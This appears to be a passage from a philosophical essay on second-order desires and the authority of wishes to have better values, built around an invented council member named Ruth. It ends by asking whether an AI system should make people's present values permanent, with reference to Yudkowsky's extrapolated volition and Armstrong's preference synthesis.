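If Ruth were merely willing to accept wisdom when it came along, she could be satisfied with her values in Frankfurt's sense. But she actively wants it, so she is inclined to alter her condition. Frankfurt could reply that she is still satisfied with her loyalty in particular, because she has no complaint against it. Yet her wish covers any of her convictions that might turn out to be mistaken, and she does not exempt her loyalty. On his account, then, her loyalty may lack full authority. Her wish would not gain that authority as a result, and perhaps neither has it.

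It would be strange, though, if people could lose their values by being modest. An old doctor who hopes to understand his patients better next year still stands by the way he treats them now, and a conceited colleague doesn't stand by anything more firmly just because he never doubts himself. *Can Aspirants Love Themselves?* (Payne 2026) raises a related difficulty for Frankfurt, who thinks that loving oneself involves being wholehearted about what one loves. People who are working their way from one set of values to another have to live with conflict between the two, so they are not wholehearted, and Frankfurt's view implies that they don't love themselves. Yet trying to become better seems to be one way of caring about oneself. This is a good reason to doubt that satisfaction is necessary for an attitude to be a person's own.

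People can have second-order desires to keep their values as well as to change them, which is a problem for a hierarchical theorist who still hopes that Ruth's wish outranks her loyalty because it is of a higher order. Suppose Ruth's cousin Martin sits on the same council and is just as loyal as she is. He is about to spend a year abroad, and he asks his wife to write to him about the town every week so that he won't come home indifferent to it. Like Ruth's wish, his is about his own desires. It also fits Frankfurt's definition better than hers does, because Martin already has the desire he wants to keep acting on. Frankfurt's willing addict, who would take steps to renew his craving if it faded, has a wish of the same kind.

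Moving up another level doesn't favor Ruth either. She can want to keep wishing for wisdom, but Martin can also want to keep wishing to stay loyal. Even if there were a good reason to rank second-order desires above first-order ones, it would support Martin's wish as well as Ruth's.

Ruth's wish could come true whether or not she stayed loyal, but Martin's requires him to stay loyal. Her wish therefore rules out less, but a wish doesn't gain authority just by being easier to fulfill. We have to look at the reasons behind each wish. A woman who joins a firm where everyone lies to customers may want to stay shocked by the lying, and we would admire her more for this than for being open to change. If Martin wants to stay loyal only because he is afraid of what his friends would say, his wish deserves less respect. The same person can also have both kinds of wish. Ruth may want to become wiser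 and also want never to stop caring about her neighbors, and knowing that both are second-order desires doesn't tell us which should give way.

### Looking again without a yardstick

Charles Taylor asks in "Responsibility for Self", also in Watson's anthology, how people can be responsible for their deepest evaluations. Sartre answered that people choose them, and that no reasons can support this choice because all reasons depend on it. Taylor objects that the young man in Sartre's own example, who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Resistance, faces a terrible dilemma only because both claims on him hold whatever he decides. If his choice had created these claims, he could end the dilemma by declaring that one of them no longer held, and he could create an equally terrible dilemma about whether to go out for an ice cream.

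In Taylor's view, people's evaluations are attempts to put an initially confused sense of what matters into words. Unlike ordinary descriptions, they partly change what they describe. When the man who overeats stops thinking of his appetite as degrading and starts thinking about his cholesterol, his wish to control himself becomes a different kind of wish. But he can't describe it any way he likes, because some descriptions are more truthful than others and some are self-deluding. Taylor thinks people's deepest evaluations are the hardest to make clear and the most open to illusion, so it always makes sense to re-examine them.

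When people ask a moral question, they usually take some standard for granted. Someone who asks whether it would be honest to use a tax loophole assumes that honesty matters. In what Taylor calls radical re-evaluation, people question terms like "honest" too, and have no neutral language for comparing the answers. They have to keep using the words they have while paying attention to what those words were meant to capture, and be ready to see the whole matter differently. Taylor compares this to working on a badly stated philosophical problem. With luck, the terms change along the way, and one answers a question one could not have asked at the start. In practice, people begin with cases where following their present values would mean doing something that worries them.

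Ruth could begin with the flood fund. She has always described her vote as loyal, but she might ask why she feels that loyalty. Perhaps it is mostly gratitude to the people who brought meals for months when her husband was ill. She might then remember that some of them drove over from the next valley. She would still value loyalty, but she would no longer think she owed it only to people in her own valley, and she would not have needed a rule to reach that view.

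This suggests a meaning for "better" that doesn't depend on facts independent of what people value. Ruth's new values would be better because they were truer to her own sense of what is important. But if putting that sense into words also changes it, she can't compare the words with the original. A person's deepest sense of what is important may also be ugly. A man might reexamine his polite opinions about foreigners and honestly conclude that he really feels contempt. Taylor's method would make him clearer about his values without making him a better person. Taylor himself concedes another limit: some evaluations become compulsive, so people can go on despising someone they have carefully judged to be admirable.

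### Learning to value something

Taylor's re-evaluator relies on her existing sense of what is important. In *Aspiration*, the philosopher Agnes Callard asks how people come to value things they didn't value before, and argues that they can't do it by endorsement. Suppose a woman values her family, her work and honesty. If she consults all three to decide whether honesty is worth valuing, she is using honesty to judge itself. If she leaves it out, she learns only what someone who cared just about family and work should think of honesty, and she isn't that person. She could ask instead whether her values fit together. In an example from *The Problem of Self-Creation* (Callard 2018), a woman discovers that as a feminist she ought to value a kind of political activism she doesn't care about. But realizing this doesn't make her value the activism. Callard adds that it doesn't give her a second-order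 value either, because someone checking whether her values are coherent has to check her higher-order values too.

The woman could then try to make herself value activism, much as people join a gym hoping they will come to enjoy exercise. Callard thinks this still doesn't explain how anyone acquires a new value, and she adapts a dilemma from the philosopher Galen Strawson to show why. If the new value follows from the woman's old ones, she is only working out the consequences of what she already cared about. If it doesn't follow from them, she has acquired it by accident or through someone else's influence, and the change is not her own doing. The same dilemma applies if she chose her old values at some earlier time, and if we keep going back, we eventually reach a child too young to choose anything.

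Callard discusses an investment banker who had wanted to be a clown since he was a teenager. His parents disapproved, so he went to MIT, worked in computers and then moved to Wall Street, but eventually he quit and enrolled in clown school. He needed courage for this, but he didn't have to learn what he valued. Callard is more interested in people who do have to learn it, whom she calls aspirants. For example, a student who wants to appreciate classical music may arrange to meet a friend at the symphony so that she can't back out and see a movie. Once there, she pinches herself to stay awake. Someone who loved the music wouldn't have to do this, and the pinching makes sense only as a step toward listening without it.

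Callard concludes that in aspiration, the future self who loves music sets the standard, and the present self is "not the lender but the borrower of normative authority". Theories of endorsement have this backward, because they assume that a person's present self sets the standard and her future self has to meet it. The student's present desires and ideas still cause her to buy the tickets, but whether they are good depends on the appreciation she hasn't yet reached. She can meet both of Strawson's demands, because her new value doesn't follow from her old ones, yet the person she is and the person she becomes are rationally connected.

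If Callard is right, her view undermines a premise of the familiar argument for anti-realism, that all reasons depend on what people already want. *Proleptic Reasons*, the chapter in which Callard gives that name to the reasons aspirants act on, argues that learning to value something new can't be analyzed as satisfying the values one has. A defender of the premise would point out that the student already wants to appreciate music, and that buying the tickets helps her do it. Callard answers that the student wants this because of the value of the music, which she grasps only in part, so her present desire can't be the whole reason.

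It matters how much the student likes music to begin with. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a review of Callard's book, objects that her aspirants respect their pursuits only intellectually and have no desire to engage in them. Most people who come to love classical music probably started with a piece they enjoyed. If so, an ordinary desire explains why they began, and the premise is easier to defend. But enjoying a tune from an advertisement doesn't explain why someone would spend five years learning to follow a string quartet. Callard accepts that this kind of enjoyment can come first, but thinks it can't explain the later work.

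The more serious difficulty is that not every future self deserves this authority. A cult recruit may also look up to the person he hopes to become, and that person will look back and be grateful. Callard can exclude him only by saying that there was nothing of value for him to learn. *Self-Creation and Responsibility*, another of her chapters, says explicitly that nobody can aspire to be a gangster if there is no value in a gangster's life, since people can't learn what isn't there. So the future self has authority because it appreciates something worth appreciating. An anti-realist can accept this about music, because the pleasures of a trained listener exist whether or not a beginner can imagine them. It is harder to say what already exists for Ruth to discover about how much she owes outsiders.

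Ruth's wish may also be too open to count as aspiration. An aspirant has an inkling of a particular value, though she may not be sure until the end that she wants to acquire it, and she needs teachers and friends who already care about it. Having an inkling differs from knowing in outline what one wants. Someone who wants an entertaining evening knows why he is finishing his work in the afternoon, even if he hasn't decided between a party and a film. Ruth has neither an outline nor an inkling. If she began to have supper with a family from the next valley, and the way they spoke about the river interested her, she might acquire an inkling. She would then have something to aspire to, but her wish would no longer be completely open.

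### The better-informed self

Even if we knew what Ruth would come to value, that alone wouldn't give her a reason to act on it now. A young doctor may expect that by fifty he will care more about money and less about his patients, as his older colleagues seem to, but that doesn't give him a reason to start overcharging people today. Someone's later values can matter to them in advance only if those values result from improvement and not just from the passage of time.

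Many philosophers, like Peter Railton, therefore look to the desires a person would have if she were fully informed. Philosophers call this fully informed version of her an ideal advisor. According to Murphy's *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (1999), this approach had become the consensus among those who define a person's well-being by her desires.

Connie Rosati attacked this view in "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995). Norlin (1995) reports that one of her arguments starts from the claim that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. According to Beaulieu's thesis (1997), Rosati denies that the judgments of our fully informed selves have normative authority for us. She thinks the view identifies a person with that person's current motives, and so can't properly address what kind of person to be. Someone's ideal may conflict with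 her motives. A timid man who wants to be brave, for instance, might not be helped by an advisor who knew everything but was still timid.

Beaulieu replies that we can count a person's ideals among her motives. The timid man's advisor would then inherit his wish to be brave as well as his fear. This seems right, and it means that Ruth's wish for wisdom can affect what her advisor would want for her. But her advisor also inherits her loyalty, and Martin's advisor inherits his wish to stay loyal. Counting ideals as motives describes the person more completely, but we still don't know which motives should shape what the advisor would want.

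David Enoch raised a more basic problem in "Why Idealize?" (2005). If I want to know the time, it makes sense to put a new battery in my watch, because the time doesn't depend on what my watch shows. If it did, I would have no such reason to improve the watch. Enoch thinks people who believe desires determine what is good are in a similar position. They have a natural reason to rely on people's actual desires, but these give implausible results. Informed desires do better, but the obvious reason to prefer them is that they are more likely to track something that is good independently of them.

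Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, answers that there is another reason. A woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, without knowing that they are incompatible, wants the marriage she falsely imagines, which she can't have. If she would still want to marry him after learning what their life together would be like, her desire is more genuinely for the actual marriage. Informing her therefore helps us find out what she really wants, and we can do it without assuming that some marriages are good whatever anyone wants. Sobel compares this to cleansing people's palates between flavors in an ice cream test. The tester doesn't assume that any flavor is the correct favorite, but she wants to be sure that people are tasting the ice cream and not their toothpaste.

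This answers Enoch well and helps Ruth somewhat. She values putting her neighbors first, but she has never had to live with what this does to the people it leaves out. If she would give up this loyalty once she vividly understood their winter, then in Sobel's sense she doesn't really want the policy she votes for. But nobody could be perfectly informed. Sobel himself pointed out that a person who has had many first kisses can't experience the next one as someone who has never been kissed. Likewise, a Ruth who knew every possible life from the inside might have lost the innocence that some of those lives require.

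Sobel also replies to the worry about alienation. Robert Noggle's *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the intuition behind desire-based views as the thought that the standards for judging a person's life must not be completely alien to her own ends. Sobel points out that something can suit a person before she wants it. When parents tell a child to try a new food because he might like it, they appeal to the child's own taste. But the child's tastes are usually settled enough to determine whether he will like the food, whereas Ruth hopes that her values themselves will change. Information might show her what she really wants without making her any kinder or braver, and she may hope to become kinder or braver as well.

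### Which later self

People's values are mixed up with their beliefs, habits and moods, so learning something can change what they care about, and the order in which they learn things may change it too. Information would be a neutral improvement if their values stayed fixed while they learned, as might happen in a machine whose programmers had written its goal separately from its beliefs.

Ruth could spend ten years thinking in two ways. She could start by living in the next valley and end by reading the history of her own town, or she could read the history first. Either way, she would learn the same facts and make no errors of logic. But starting in the valley would make her nearly impartial, while starting with the history would make her more loyal than ever, and she would see the valley's families through that history. Each Ruth would be content with her own values and think the other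 had gone wrong.

A moral realist can say that at most one of the two Ruths is right, even if we can't tell which. An anti-realist has to choose between them another way, and he can't choose the better-informed one, because they know the same things. He could consult the attitudes Ruth has today about how she would like to change. She probably trusts long conversations more than flattery, and trusts herself more when she is rested than when she is frightened. These attitudes would rule out the brainwashers, but she may never have thought about whether to visit the valley before or after reading the history. He could instead ask what a wiser Ruth would say about how to become wise, but the two Ruths would give different answers, and he would already have to know which of them was wiser.

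If so, there is no single set of values that Ruth would have on reflection. The idea can still be useful, because the two Ruths may agree about a great deal. If both think the council should never again leave anyone without heating, it hardly matters which she consults. The problem arises only where they differ, as they may well do about how to divide a flood fund.

Where they differ, Ruth can't discover which later self to heed, but she can choose. She might give more weight to the self who had lived among the people her votes affect. This would be partly a decision about who to be, and she would have to make it with the values she has now. She has good reason not to decide everything early, since decent people have often been badly wrong about whom they could ignore, and she probably hasn't heard of all the alternatives. But she has to decide some things eventually if she is to have any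 values. If she resolved to accept whatever ten years of reflection produced, she would already have decided to trust that process more than any of her present convictions. That suits some people, while others would rather keep a few convictions, such as never abandoning a neighbor in trouble, and leave the rest open.

The values Ruth would come to have can therefore bind her now only through something already true of her, such as a disposition that better information would bring out, or her decision to trust one way of changing over another. If she decides to trust the self she would be after living in the next valley, she has a reason to go and stay there for a while, but not yet a reason to vote for the valley, because she can't be sure that self would.

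## Overriding, outweighing and suspending first-order values

Ruth's current values give her reasons against staying in the next valley. She would miss meetings at which her neighbors need her vote, and she might come home less loyal to them. Whether she should go depends on how much her wish to become wiser counts when it conflicts with her other values. Philosophers and economists can represent preferences about preferences, but they need a further rule to get from such a preference to a decision.

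### Ranking preferences and ranking actions

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave an early formal treatment in "Preference among Preferences" (1974). His example, which Ji (2025), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, summarizes, is a heavy smoker who prefers smoking to abstaining but would rather be someone who prefers abstaining. Moutafakis (1987), in *Richard C. Jeffrey’s Logic of First and Higher-Order Preferences*, explains that Jeffrey writes preferences with a connective, "Pref", which joins two sentences as a logician's arrow does. The result is itself a sentence, so it can stand on either side of another "Pref". If S means "I smoke" and A means "I abstain", the smoker's preferences are:

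S Pref A

(A Pref S) Pref (S Pref A)

A smoker may prefer smoking to abstaining and yet wish he preferred abstaining. These preferences don't contradict each other, because they compare different things, but the combination may still look irrational, since the preference he wants would presumably lead him to abstain, which he ranks below smoking. He can't simply answer that abstaining is healthier, because he has presumably taken his health into account already. But he may dread abstaining while he still craves cigarettes. He could rank abstaining contentedly first, smoking second and abstaining miserably last. As he is now, he could only abstain miserably, so he prefers to smoke. If his preference changed, he could abstain contentedly.

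On this ranking, the smoker has no reason to refuse a cigarette tonight, unless refusing would help weaken his craving, but he has an excellent reason to take a pill that would end his taste for cigarettes. His second-order preference therefore matters mainly for actions that change or preserve his preferences. Ruth's vote on the flood fund is like smoking the cigarette, while making her values permanent would be like destroying the only pill. The smoker's ranking is a simple way to carry out a proposal Ji mentions, which is to make second-order preferences part of the analysis of first-order ones.

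In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen made the more ambitious proposal that we express moral judgments by ranking our rankings of options. Economists often describe a person by a single ranking of her options, but Sen doubted that one ranking could represent her interests, her moral views and her choices at once. According to *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012), he thought John Harsanyi had made progress by giving each person two rankings, one for her ethical preferences and one for her subjective preferences, but objected that Harsanyi gave people no basis for choosing when the two conflict.

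Suppose Ruth can give the whole flood fund to her town, split it, or give it all to the valley. Leaving ties aside, there are six ways to rank these options, and her moral view could be a ranking of those six rankings. She could then compare two imperfect rankings, which is useful if she doubts she could ever live up to the best one.

Sen's objection to Harsanyi is also a problem for Sen's own proposal. Ruth and a colleague might both prefer to give the money to the town, but think it would be better to prefer splitting it. If Ruth votes for the town because she prefers it, and her colleague votes for the split because he would like to prefer it, neither has misread either ranking. To say that one of them voted wrongly, we need a rule about how a ranking of preferences should affect what people do.

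### Three rules

One possible rule is overriding, under which even the faintest higher-order wish prevails in every conflict with first-order desires, which only break ties. Philosophers call this kind of priority lexical because dictionaries order words the same way, putting every word that begins with "a" before every word that begins with "b", whatever the later letters are.

If second-order wishes overrode first-order values, Ruth would have to make some absurd choices. Suppose a seminar in a distant city has one chance in a thousand of making her slightly wiser, but attending means missing the vote on whether her town gets a flood wall. She would have to go, even if her wish for wisdom was only a passing mood. The rule would also give priority to wishes to have a desire merely for its benefits, like the wish of the woman in debt to crave mud. And it doesn't settle what someone should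 do when her second-order wishes conflict.

Outweighing avoids these results by weighing the wish against first-order desires, so that either can prevail depending on their relative strength. This fits Arpaly and Schroeder's whole-self view, since an attitude's depth could determine its weight. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong has also proposed giving weights to people's meta-preferences.

Suspending a value takes it out of a decision instead of weighing something against it. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz introduced the idea of an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. For example, a woman on a hiring panel may learn that her nephew has applied for the job. She has a reason to help him, but her role gives her a reason not to act on it. The role takes her affection out of the decision without counting against the nephew, and she needn't care about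 the role more than she cares about him. Daniel's policy of giving no weight to his desire for revenge did much the same.

If Ruth adopts this rule, the values under review don't count against reviewing them. When she decides whether to stay in the valley, she ignores the fact that the visit might weaken her loyalty. Her loyalty still counts when she votes on the flood fund, because that vote isn't about whether to review her values. She also still counts whatever she isn't reviewing, such as the cost of the trip or the needs of her sick mother. This seems sensible for the same reason that a firm shouldn't let an accountant vote on whether to audit his own books.

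Some philosophers deny that exclusionary reasons exist. They could say that the woman on the panel just has a very weighty reason to choose the best candidate. To test this, we might imagine that her nephew will lose his home if he doesn't get the job. If this should make a difference to her vote, her reason to help him was only outweighed before. If it would still be improper for her to consider it, her role excludes that reason.

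A mere wish may also not be enough to exclude a value from a decision. A hiring panel's purpose explains why its members should ignore family ties. But suppose a married man wonders whether he could come to value solitude, and would have to leave home for a year to find out. His love for his wife surely counts against going, even though it is one of the values he would be reviewing. A wish probably needs support, such as a reason to distrust the value in question, before it can exclude that value from the decision. Even then, the review cannot suspend every value. If Ruth suspended all of hers, nothing would count against spending the rest of her life on the review, and she would have no standpoint from which to conduct it.

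### An invented example

This example uses invented numbers to show where the rules differ. Suppose the AI system can either fix Ruth's values or leave them open. Fixing them scores 100 by her present values, because she will always govern as she now thinks she should. If they are left open, there is a 0.7 probability that she will keep them, which also scores 100, and a 0.3 probability that they will change, in which case her later decisions will score only 20 by her present values. Leaving them open therefore has an expected score of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76, which is 24 less than fixing them.

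If Ruth went only by her present values, she would choose to keep them from changing. She wouldn't have to be selfish or narrow-minded to do so, since a generous person has the same kind of reason to make sure she stays generous.

We can now give her wish to grow a weight of w, between 0 and 1, and her present values the remaining weight, 1 − w. We assume that her wish scores 100 if her values stay open and 0 if the system fixes them. Fixing them then scores a total of 100(1 − w), and keeping them open scores a total of 76(1 − w) + 100w. Keeping them open is better if 100w is greater than 24(1 − w), so w must exceed 24/124, or about 0.19.

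If her values would change with a probability of 0.9, staying open would score only 28 by her present values, and w would have to exceed about 0.42 for the wish to make up for the loss of 72. On this calculation, the more growth would change Ruth, the more weight her wish would need to justify it. That is awkward, because people with a lot to learn would need the strongest wishes.

The result depends on what Ruth wishes for. The calculation treats her wish as fully met if her values stay open, even if they never change. Suppose instead that she wants them to change, and that any change would be an improvement. Staying open then scores 30 for her wish if the probability of change is 0.3, and 90 if it is 0.9. The gain to her wish is now proportional to the loss to her present values, so w must exceed about 0.44 in both cases.

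But if Ruth wants actual change, the system could also change her values immediately, which would score 20 by her present values and 100 for her wish. Changing them is best if w is above 0.44, and fixing them is best if w is below it. Staying open is never the best of the three, because it is a gamble between the outcomes of the other two, so its expected score can't exceed the higher of their scores. The weighted sum favors openness only if Ruth wants to be able to change, or if keeping her values open would help her tell good changes from bad ones.

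If her wish overrides her other values, she should keep them open however small w is. Suspending seems to have the same result if all 24 points are a loss only by the values under review. But if 9 of those points come from something she isn't reviewing, such as her promise to have the school rebuilt by spring, those 9 still count. If she weighs what is left in the ordinary way, w must exceed 9/109, or about 0.08, for her to keep her values open. A modest wish would then be enough to open her loyalty to review, but a very faint one would not justify risking the school.

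### Whether the weights mean anything

The figure of 0.19 is less exact than it looks, because it depends on treating 100 points for the wish as comparable to 100 points for Ruth's present values. If we scored the fulfilled wish at 50 instead, w would have to exceed about 0.32, although nothing about Ruth would have changed.

Decision theorists usually settle such questions by asking which gambles a person would take. Ji describes how the philosopher Sören Halldén tried to do this for second-order preferences. A man who needs brain surgery will lose the ability to distinguish either water from gasoline or orange juice from grape juice. He likes both juices more than water, but he would choose to go on preferring water to gasoline. Halldén thinks this preference is worth more to the man because water and gasoline are further apart in value than the two juices. The man would also rather toss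 a coin between water and grape juice than between orange juice and gasoline, which shows that the gap between water and gasoline is larger.

As Ji points out, Halldén assumes that the man's preferences are already ideal by his own standards. The method therefore measures how much someone would mind losing a preference he has, while Ruth needs to know how much weight to give her wish for values she lacks. If we offered her gambles, she would have to decide whether to answer as a loyal neighbor or as someone who hopes to improve, and her answers might depend on which she chose.

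Ruth's behavior won't settle the matter either. In Ji's model, the value of choosing option x from a menu A is v(x) − v(r(A)), where v measures how good an option is by the person's ideal, and r(A) is the menu option with which she compares her choice. While the menu stays the same, v(r(A)) is constant, so nobody could tell from her choices whether she has a second-order preference or an ordinary one. Someone who studied Ruth's votes on the flood fund could learn a good deal about what she puts first without learning how much weight her wish to grow has.

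Adding up desires of different kinds can even lead to a contradiction. *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire* (Skow 2009) discusses the theory that a person's welfare at a given time is the total strength of her satisfied desires minus the total strength of her frustrated ones. Suppose a man's ordinary desires add up to −6, and he also wants, with a strength of 10, to be badly off. If this desire is satisfied, his total is 4, so he isn't badly off and the desire is frustrated. If it is frustrated, his total is −16, so he is badly off and the desire is satisfied. Skow thinks the theory can avoid the contradiction by allowing desires to be satisfied to some degree. Ruth's wish isn't about her total, so her example is consistent, but Skow's case shows that we can't always count a desire about one's own welfare along with one's other desires.

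Charles Taylor's strong evaluator would object to weighing wishes against values at all. If Ruth decided that part of her loyalty was contempt for outsiders, she wouldn't look for a wish strong enough to outweigh the contempt.

Still, people make rough comparisons of this kind all the time. A father may give up two evenings a week for a course he hopes will make him more patient, but refuse to give up five. He doesn't need to measure patience in units to know that five would be too many. People can use outweighing to guide their own choices in this way, even if nobody else could calculate the weights they assign.

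### Desires that are later replaced

The loss of 24 points also assumes that Ruth's later life should be judged by the values she has today. If her loyalty disappears, she won't be unhappy that her town no longer comes first. We could instead judge each part of her life by the values she has at the time. If she did as well by her new values as by her old ones, staying open would score 100 whether or not she changed, and any weight for her wish would be enough.

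In *Hidden Desires*, Yu (2022) discusses a similar problem for the view that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. In an example from the philosopher Dale Dorsey, Faith is an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to become an astronaut. She can take the final tests, which she would pass, or take a pill that permanently replaces her ambition with an equally strong desire to be the pilot she already is. Either way, she ends up with a satisfied desire of the same strength. Yet it seems she should take the tests for her own sake.

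Dorsey answers that Faith's reasons depend on what she wants now, and that self-interest can't count for or against changing what she will want. Yu finds this implausible. A man who badly wants to be taller but can't grow would be much better off if he were content with his height. He seems to have a reason to change the desire, even though he doesn't yet want to be the height he is.

Yu's own solution is that Faith probably has other desires that we overlook, such as a desire to keep the ambitions that make her who she is. Suppose her ambition has a strength of 5 and her desire to keep it has a strength of 3. If she becomes an astronaut, her total is 8. If she takes the pill, she gets 5 for her new desire and loses 3 because she wanted to keep the old one, for a total of 2. The pill might also give her a desire of strength 3 to have lost her ambition, but her total would still be 5. The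 desire to have lost her ambition would need a strength of 6 to make the options equal.

In this arithmetic, the ambition that Faith loses isn't counted, but her frustrated desire to keep it counts as a loss. Yu could defend the difference by saying that losing the ambition is exactly what Faith wanted to avoid. But suppose the pill also replaced her desire to keep the ambition with a satisfied desire of the same strength. If we ignored both of her old desires, the totals would be equal at 8. To avoid this result, Yu has to count the frustration of a desire that Faith no longer has, and then we need a reason not to count her lost ambition too. The solution also does more for Ruth's cousin Martin, who wants to stay loyal, than for Ruth.

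Skow mentions someone who now wants chocolate cake on his next birthday but won't want it when the day comes. The theory as Skow states it counts the man's present desire as satisfied if he is going to get the cake, though he notes that others may prefer a version that excludes such cases. Excluding them seems right for cake, because most people who want cake next month want it only if they will still feel like eating it. Ruth's loyalty is different, because she wants her neighbors to be safe in their houses whether or not she goes on caring about them. Similarly, a man who is losing his memory wants somebody to feed his children after he has forgotten them.

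So Ruth can lose something by her present values even if she never feels the loss. How much the loss should count may depend on how her loyalty ends. If she gives it up because she discovers that it rested on a false belief about the valley's families, she loses little that she would want to keep even now. She loses more if it wears away through neglect. Suppose she counts half the loss because half of the possible changes would come from such discoveries. The loss then falls from 24 points to 12, and w has to exceed only about 0.11. But if replaced desires never counted, anyone who wanted to change Ruth could remove her objections by completing the change.

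### A veto or a mandate

Ruth's wish might have enough authority to prevent anyone from making her present values permanent, but not enough to require that they change. We can call the first power a veto on permanence and the second a mandate to change.

An open wish like hers supports a veto much better than a mandate, because making her values permanent would defeat the wish whatever wisdom turns out to be, whereas no particular change is sure to fulfill it. A veto also leaves her free to vote out of loyalty tonight, and it can have exceptions. Sharon, who recovered from her addiction to marijuana, could accept a treatment that made her recovery permanent and still want to keep the rest of her values open to change.

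Suspending a value supports only a veto, because it removes an objection to reviewing the value but lets Ruth keep it afterwards. Overriding the value would support a mandate as soon as someone identified a change that would make her wiser. Outweighing it could support either a veto or a mandate, depending on how much weight her wish has and on whether she wants to be able to change or to have changed.

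Ruth might also want a veto for a reason unrelated to growth. In Ji's model, a person with a "purely libertarian" attitude compares her choice with the worst option on the menu, so for her making any choice is at least as good as having no alternative. A person with a "purely paternalistic" attitude compares her choice with the best option, so for her having no alternative is at least as good as making any choice. If Ruth has the libertarian attitude, she can value being loyal when she could have been otherwise, which would give her a reason to refuse permanence even if she were certain never to change. A person who mainly feared making mistakes might welcome permanence.

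Frankfurt's early theory gives little support to a veto or a mandate, since Ruth's wish doesn't side with any of her existing desires. His later theory would give her a strong claim to a veto if she couldn't help caring about becoming wiser, but it would give Martin an equally strong claim to permanence if he couldn't help caring about staying as he is.

Watson's theory supports a veto more clearly if Ruth judges some of her values to be mistaken. An editor who expects errors in a manuscript has a reason not to print it yet, even though he can't correct them until he finds them. Ruth likewise has a reason not to make all her values permanent, but no reason yet to change any particular one. If she later judges a particular value to be mistaken, that judgment will give her a reason to change it, and her general wish for wisdom will add little.

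Bratman can defend a veto on permanence without giving the wish much weight, because permanence would leave Ruth like Ulysses tied to the mast if she ever changed her mind. Korsgaard's rule against stopping reflection too early also counts against permanence. Neither argument implies that Ruth must change, and Bratman's presumption in favor of existing policies counts somewhat against her doing so.

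The best support for a mandate comes from theories that give authority to an improved version of the person. If a fully informed Ruth would want her present self to care less about loyalty, then on Railton's definition the change would be good for her, whether or not she had ever wished for it. A further argument would be needed to show that anyone else may bring it about. Callard also gives authority to a later and better self, but mainly over what an aspirant does in trying to become that person. The student at the symphony may have good reason to pinch herself awake, but her reason doesn't entitle anyone else to pinch her.

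## Wishes to grow and an AI that could fix present values

An AI system that manages Ruth's town is in the position of a stranger sitting next to the student at the symphony. It affects someone who wants to improve, and it could do much more to her than pinch her. We can state the argument that it should at least leave her able to change as three premises and a conclusion:

1. There are no moral facts to wait for, because nothing is good or bad independently of what people value.
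2. Many people wish to have better values than they have now.
3. This wish has authority over their present values.
4. So an AI system should not make those values permanent.

If the first premise is wrong, the conclusion still holds, because lock-in is then open to the realist's objection that people's present values may be false. Someone who is unsure about moral realism can therefore object to lock-in without first deciding whether realism is true.

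The second premise is easy to agree with. Nearly everyone would tell a pollster they would like to be wiser, just as they would say yes to being fitter, but far fewer would spend a weekend listening to criticism of their behavior. The argument also covers only people who have the wish. Ruth's cousin Martin wants to stay as loyal as he is, and the four steps give no reason for a system to keep his values open.

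### Whether the third premise is true

None of the accounts of authority makes the third premise true of everyone who wishes to grow. An open wish like Ruth's has no special authority on Frankfurt's early theory or on Velleman's. It has some on Frankfurt's later theory if she can't help caring about it, on the whole-self view if it is deeply rooted in her life, and on Bratman's theory if she has turned it into a policy.

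Watson's theory gives the wish more support, but that support weakens if we accept the first premise. For Watson, Ruth's wish has authority if it comes from a judgment that some of her values are mistaken. People who wish to be wiser usually assume that there is something to be wise about. If Ruth became convinced that there are no moral facts, she could still judge that her values fit together badly, or that she would want something else if she knew more. But she might also conclude that there was less to hope for than she had thought, and her wish might weaken. Callard's theory has the same difficulty, since she holds that nobody can aspire to a value that doesn't exist. On both theories, the third premise is easier to accept if the first is false.

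Korsgaard's rule against stopping reflection too early and Railton's definition of a person's good can both count against making values permanent, whatever Ruth wishes now. They therefore protect Martin as much as Ruth. An anti-realist can accept either theory, but then no longer needs the second premise.

The argument's conclusion requires only that a person's wish to grow can rule out making her present values permanent, not that it can override her other values. We can therefore replace the third premise with a weaker one: if a person's wish to grow is deep, or rests on a judgment or policy of hers, it gives her a strong reason not to let anyone make her present values permanent. This premise is plausible on most of the theories. But it concerns only what Ruth has reason to do, and the conclusion is about what a machine should do.

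### Predicting a better self

The idea that an AI should consider people's wishes about their own values dates to at least 2004. In "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed that a very powerful system should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". He added that the system should extrapolate people's wishes in the way they would want it to. Second-order desires therefore affect both which version of Ruth the system tries to predict and how it makes the prediction.

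Yudkowsky didn't think the answer would always be clear. He called the unpredictability of an extrapolation its "spread", the degree to which it contradicts itself its "muddle", and the difficulty of explaining the result to the person as she is now its "distance". He wanted the system to act only where the extrapolated wishes of different people agreed. His approach handles one of Ruth's difficulties well. Her extrapolation has a large spread, because she might end up nearly impartial or more loyal than ever depending on what she learned first, so the system shouldn't act on either result.

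But predicting what Ruth would value after ten years of reflection doesn't fulfill her wish to become wiser, any more than hiring an interpreter fulfills a man's wish to speak Italian. If the system divided the flood fund as a wiser Ruth would, the valley's families might be better off, but Ruth would have learned nothing and might not recognize the decision as hers. The proposal also helps Ruth less than it helps Martin, because he knows what sort of person he wishes he were. Yudkowsky meant the procedure as a starting point that its own results could replace, so it need not lock anything in. For Ruth, though, it matters a good deal whether the system waits for her to change or acts as if she already had.

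### Weighing the wish

Stuart Armstrong gives people's wishes about their values a more limited role. Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) introduces his research agenda, in which designers supply assumptions and a method, and the AI does most of the inferring of what a person prefers. The result is a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. Armstrong says he is constructing this function, not discovering it. People's preferences are partial and often contradictory, so Ruth has no complete set of true preferences that anyone could check the result against. Her meta-preferences are among the inputs, and they also affect how the system combines the others.

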